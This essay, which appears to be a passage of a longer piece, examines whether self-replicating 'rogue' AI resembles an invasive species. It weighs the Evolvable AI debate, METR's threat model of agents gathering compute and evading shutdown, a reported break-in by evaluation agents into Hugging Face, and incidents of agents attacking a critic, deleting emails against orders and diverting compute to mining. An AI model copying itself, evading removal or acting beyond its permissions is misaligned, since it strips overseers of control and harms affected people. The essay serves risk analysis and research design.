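Hendrycks is mostly worried about agents that companies and armies choose to use, whereas the brown tree snake reached Guam by accident. But others have applied his conclusion to escaped AI. A forum post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that it will be too late to act once AI can evolve by itself, because natural selection favours AI over humans. Hendrycks had described that outcome as a likely result of competition that people might still prevent. Other people used his qualified claim as a premise, as they did with the qualified claim that invasive species are the "second-greatest threat" to biodiversity.

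In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher published a related warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. They think evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without being intelligent.

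The comparison with invasive species seems to come from the press. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, attributes it to experts, but none of the researchers quoted in the article makes it. Neither the press release nor the team's later reply to a critic mentions invasive species. The researchers' examples include bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics and pests that evolve resistance to pesticides.

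Resistance and invasion are different problems. A resistant bacterium may belong to a species that has lived in people for thousands of years, and it becomes harder to kill because repeated treatment favours the strains that survive it. The snake on Guam didn't need to evolve anything new to eat the birds, because they had no defence against it. Someone who thinks AI will evolve ways around our controls is making an argument about resistance, and evidence about invasions does little to support it.

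### Domesticated or feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) answered Hendrycks by comparing AI development to animal breeding. Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control, which makes house cats only partly domesticated. Companies and customers want helpful, obedient AI systems, so selection by people needn't produce selfish ones.

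In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applied this argument to the PNAS paper by Müller and his co-authors, and the journal published a shorter version as a letter in July 2026. He disagrees with them about cases such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors think techniques like this are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests used to select which agents have offspring.

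They also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because many users can select for different traits, including the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central direction, and that if criminals breed AI for crime, the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution. That is a fair point about the cause, but it doesn't address concerns about the crime itself.

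Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also selected for behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics.

Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild could become dangerous, and he expects some to escape eventually. Domestication gives less reason for confidence in escaped AI than in systems people still control. Goats and cats had lived with people for thousands of years before ships took them to islands, where they destroyed native plants and birds. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped AI might stay fairly docile too. But goats stripped islands of their plants without turning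 against people. According to the press release, an AI population that copies itself efficiently could similarly take resources people need to survive.

### Whether lack of authorization predicts harm

Like "non-native," "unauthorized" describes a population's origin, not its effects. Ecologists had to test whether foreign origin predicts harm, and found that it seemed to for predators but not for large plant-eating mammals. A similar test for AI would compare authorized and unauthorized populations of similar size and ability, using the same measure of harm for both. None of the writers in this debate cites such a comparison.

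There is reason to expect rogue AI populations to do harm at a higher rate than authorized systems, because an authorized system's operator can usually switch it off and may have to pay for the damage, while a rogue population has no operator. But authorized systems, which are the ones Hendrycks mostly fears, are far more numerous and have access to more of what people depend on, so they could still do most of the damage.

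The definition of "rogue" can also settle by accident whether rogue AI is harmful. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Bengio uses this definition sensibly, to ask how such a system might come about. But it would be circular to apply "rogue" in his sense to every unauthorized copy and then conclude that unauthorized copies threaten humanity. Sagoff objected to the same circularity in ecologists' definitions of harm.

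Critics of invasion biology wanted managers to look at a species' traits and effects, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest something similar for AI. They want regulators to check whether a system has five properties:

- it can start new copies or instances of itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
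- some versions do better than others, for example by earning more or evading detection
- it can reach outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computing

The list resembles Australia's questions about imported plants, and it applies to both authorized and unauthorized systems. But researchers could check the Australian test against plants whose later behaviour they knew. Rana and Singh have no comparable set of AI systems, so nobody can yet say how many harmless systems their test would flag or how many dangerous ones it would miss. The properties they describe also make evolution possible, but may not predict harm. Ricciardi and Cohen found that even a non-native species' actual spread was a poor guide to the damage it did.

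### Incidents without a total

In March, Fortune (2026) described three incidents from the previous three weeks. One AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Fortune called the incidents "a pattern" and said the debate over rogue AI could be "laid to rest".

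The incidents show that agents can do these things. To learn how often they do, we would need to know how many agents were running in those weeks and how many incidents went unreported. Three failures among a thousand agents would be alarming, but three among ten million could mean that agents are very reliable. Journalists also have more reason to write about an agent that attacks its critic than one that completes a routine task. The same selection bias affects studies of notorious weeds.

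Comparing AI with invasive species adds more selection bias, because the writer has picked the comparison from harmful cases. The brown tree snake shows that a few introduced individuals can cause enormous damage, but it doesn't show how likely such damage is from a new kind of organism, let alone from software.

### From a break-in to a growing population

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, published a threat model in 2024 in which agents obtain money and computing power, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Its August 2026 report is about a real incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in is evidence that agents can coordinate an unauthorized attack, but it doesn't show that a population of them could keep growing after people started trying to remove it.

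Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. In terms of the stages of a biological invasion, this is evidence about transport and introduction, but not yet about establishment, which would require copies to survive and replace those that people shut down. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but they think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

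Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model of what growth would require. Suppose a population has N agents, which work together to gain access to more computers. The expected change over one attempt is

N × (κp − μ)

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the meantime. The population grows only if κp is greater than μ.

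If larger groups are better at breaking into computers, p rises with N. Suppose, with invented numbers, that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so the population grows only if an attempt has more than a 20 percent chance of success. Ten agents with a 10 percent chance would lose half an agent per attempt on average. A thousand agents with a 40 percent chance would gain 100, even if each agent were no more capable. Ecologists call this threshold a strong Allee effect. Because of it, a safety test on ten agents might be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave.

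The result depends on how many agents are lost. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the fraction lost stays the same as the population grows and that computers to take over don't run short, though they recognize that a large population might be easier to detect. If defenders removed 30 percent of the thousand agents during each attempt, the population would shrink by 100 instead of growing by 100. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't use it to predict real populations. It is useful because it shows what people would need to measure first.

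### Computer worms as a precedent

Boudry thinks we already have a record of something close to feral AI. Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves without permission since the 1980s, and some change their own code to avoid detection. A new one may have an advantage for a while, but defenders catch up long before it infects every computer. In a comment on his essay, Boudry calls this a "decades-long natural experiment" and notes that the internet has survived it. He expects a permanent arms race with escaped AI, in which well-behaved AI systems help hunt it down.

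Computer worms are a better precedent than a weed or a snake, because they run on the same machines and face the same defenders that a rogue AI population would. They also show that copying without permission is not enough to cause a catastrophe.

But AI agents differ from worms in ways that affect both growth and loss. A worm usually relies on weaknesses its author built it to exploit, whereas an agent might find new ones and so be more likely to succeed. On the other hand, a worm can run unnoticed on an ordinary computer, while a capable AI model needs a lot of expensive hardware. Another of Boudry's readers doubted that an AI could hide the theft of so much computing power. We can't tell from the history of worms which difference matters more, just as nobody on Guam could have predicted from a record of garden weeds what a tree snake would do.

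Only a fairly long record of rogue AI populations could supply the missing base rate. Suppose ten populations appeared and all died out. If the true chance of one establishing itself were 26 percent, all ten would still die out about 5 percent of the time, so the record couldn't confidently rule out a risk that high. After 1,000 failures, it could rule out anything much above 0.3 percent, provided the later populations were no more capable than the earlier ones. Ecologists have records of 971 introduced bird species, but the writers in this debate don't cite even one rogue AI population that has sustained itself.

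About 9 or 10 percent of established species have documented harm. Without a similar record for rogue AI, nobody can conclude from that figure that 90 percent of rogue populations would do little damage, or from Guam that the next one would be a disaster.

### Whether human society is a naive island

Boudry also finds reassurance in biology, writing that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. That may be true of species that have long lived together, but many of the exceptions are introduced species, such as the rosy wolfsnail. The only exception Boudry mentions is early humans, who hunted large mammals to extinction, and he attributes this to their intelligence. The snail had no such advantage, but its prey had never faced a predator like it.

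The lesson from biology depends on whether human society is more like an island that has never had a predator or a community that has lived with predators similar to the new one. One reason to doubt the island comparison is that birds need generations to evolve a defence, while people can sometimes repair a software flaw within days. People have also dealt with computer worms for decades, which may have prepared them for AI in the way that the Pacific rat seems to have prepared skinks for black rats. They also have some experience with AI systems, though mostly ones that carry out requests and don't multiply by themselves.

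In another respect, the world's computers may be more vulnerable than an island. When a species disappears from Guam, it may survive on another island that the snakes can't reach. Computers all over the world are connected and often run the same software, so a method that works against one may work against millions.

Researchers could test how prepared defenders are by putting computer worms and groups of AI agents into a sealed copy of a company's network, then asking its security staff to find and remove both without knowing which was which. If the staff removed agents about as quickly as worms, their experience would seem to carry over. If agents survived much longer, or if the share removed fell as the groups got bigger, the comparison with a naive island would seem more apt. The staff should also face the agents several times, because inexperienced defenders who learn quickly are in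 a much better position than flightless birds facing a new predator.

Crawley and Tanaka propose part of this. They want developers to deploy increasingly large groups of agents in controlled environments, measure how the groups' hacking ability grows, and estimate the size at which a population would start growing rapidly. The comparison with worms would add a baseline. Even a good result would have limits, since a company's network doesn't include the power grids and hospitals where a real outbreak could do the most harm.

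### Precaution without a base rate

Acting before the evidence is complete can be reasonable. The screening of imported plants shows that blocking something that is probably harmless can be worthwhile if the harmful cases are bad enough. But economists had at least rough estimates of how often imported plants become harmful, how much damage they do and what benefits are lost by blocking them, while the equivalent figures for rogue AI are all guesses.

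Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that when experts think society might collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

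These two rules can give different advice. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires considering what it costs and how much it reduces the risk. Planning for the worst outcome doesn't, so it leads to the same response whether the chance of collapse is one in ten or one in ten billion. Planning this way also depends heavily on who counts as an expert. Müller and colleagues find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but they had read and used his paper, so the two opinions aren't independent. Chew raised a related worry about the experts behind the data on threatened fish.

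Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that the precautionary principle ignores the harm done by refusing a technology. He mentions countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. But he takes seriously an exception for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the principle, allows that exception.

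Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost and how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion. A rule that costs $1 billion is worth having if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one in 100,000, while a rule that costs $1 trillion must lower it by more than one in 100. If the disaster could end human civilization, the loss can't be expressed in dollars, but people would still have to decide which precautions to fund first.

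It seems few people would lose much from a ban on releasing AI agents designed to copy themselves. Both Boudry and Müller's team support such a ban, much as Davis and Simberloff both support border controls. According to the press release, the team also says AI reproduction must stay under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". This wider recommendation is harder to assess. If it meant ending the free sharing and modification of AI models, many people would lose something useful, and the team would need better evidence that the rule prevents harm.

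The argument from antibiotic resistance does support acting early. Müller and his co-authors reason that any incomplete attempt to remove an evolving population will favour the members best at escaping, and Boudry agrees. If they are right, a long campaign against an established AI population could make it harder to remove, and preventing its release would be worth more than the cost of the campaign it avoids.

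### Metaphors and doubters

Invasion biologists have argued for years about whether "invasive" means spread or harm, and the AI debate has had a similar misunderstanding. In their April paper, Müller and his co-authors asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry took this as a claim that disaster was close, and objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have bred AI from the start. Müller and his co-authors replied that he had misread them. They had meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could reach humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

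Boudry doubts that as well, but historians and virologists can at least examine it. The metaphor had let one side make a claim about regulation that the other took as a claim about timing. "Invasive AI" could easily cause the same confusion. It might mean that a system spreads without permission, that it does harm, that people have no defence against it, or that nobody can remove it. Writers who specify which they mean give readers a claim they can check. Boudry's own term "arms race" can also mislead, because it suggests that the two sides would be roughly equal in strength, which is part of what he needs to show.

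The dispute over denialism is a reason to be careful about accusing people who doubt the risks of rogue AI of denial. The accusation makes sense only when there is well-supported evidence to deny. Invasion biologists have such evidence for some claims, such as the damage done by rats on islands, but they ran into trouble when they also accused people who doubted the general risk. For AI, Müller and colleagues themselves write that there is no consensus on the level of existential threat or on the specific risks of evolvable AI, so Fortune was wrong to declare the debate over after three incidents. Denying that agents broke into Hugging Face would mean rejecting evidence, but people can accept that it happened and still doubt the forecast that such agents could sustain a growing population.
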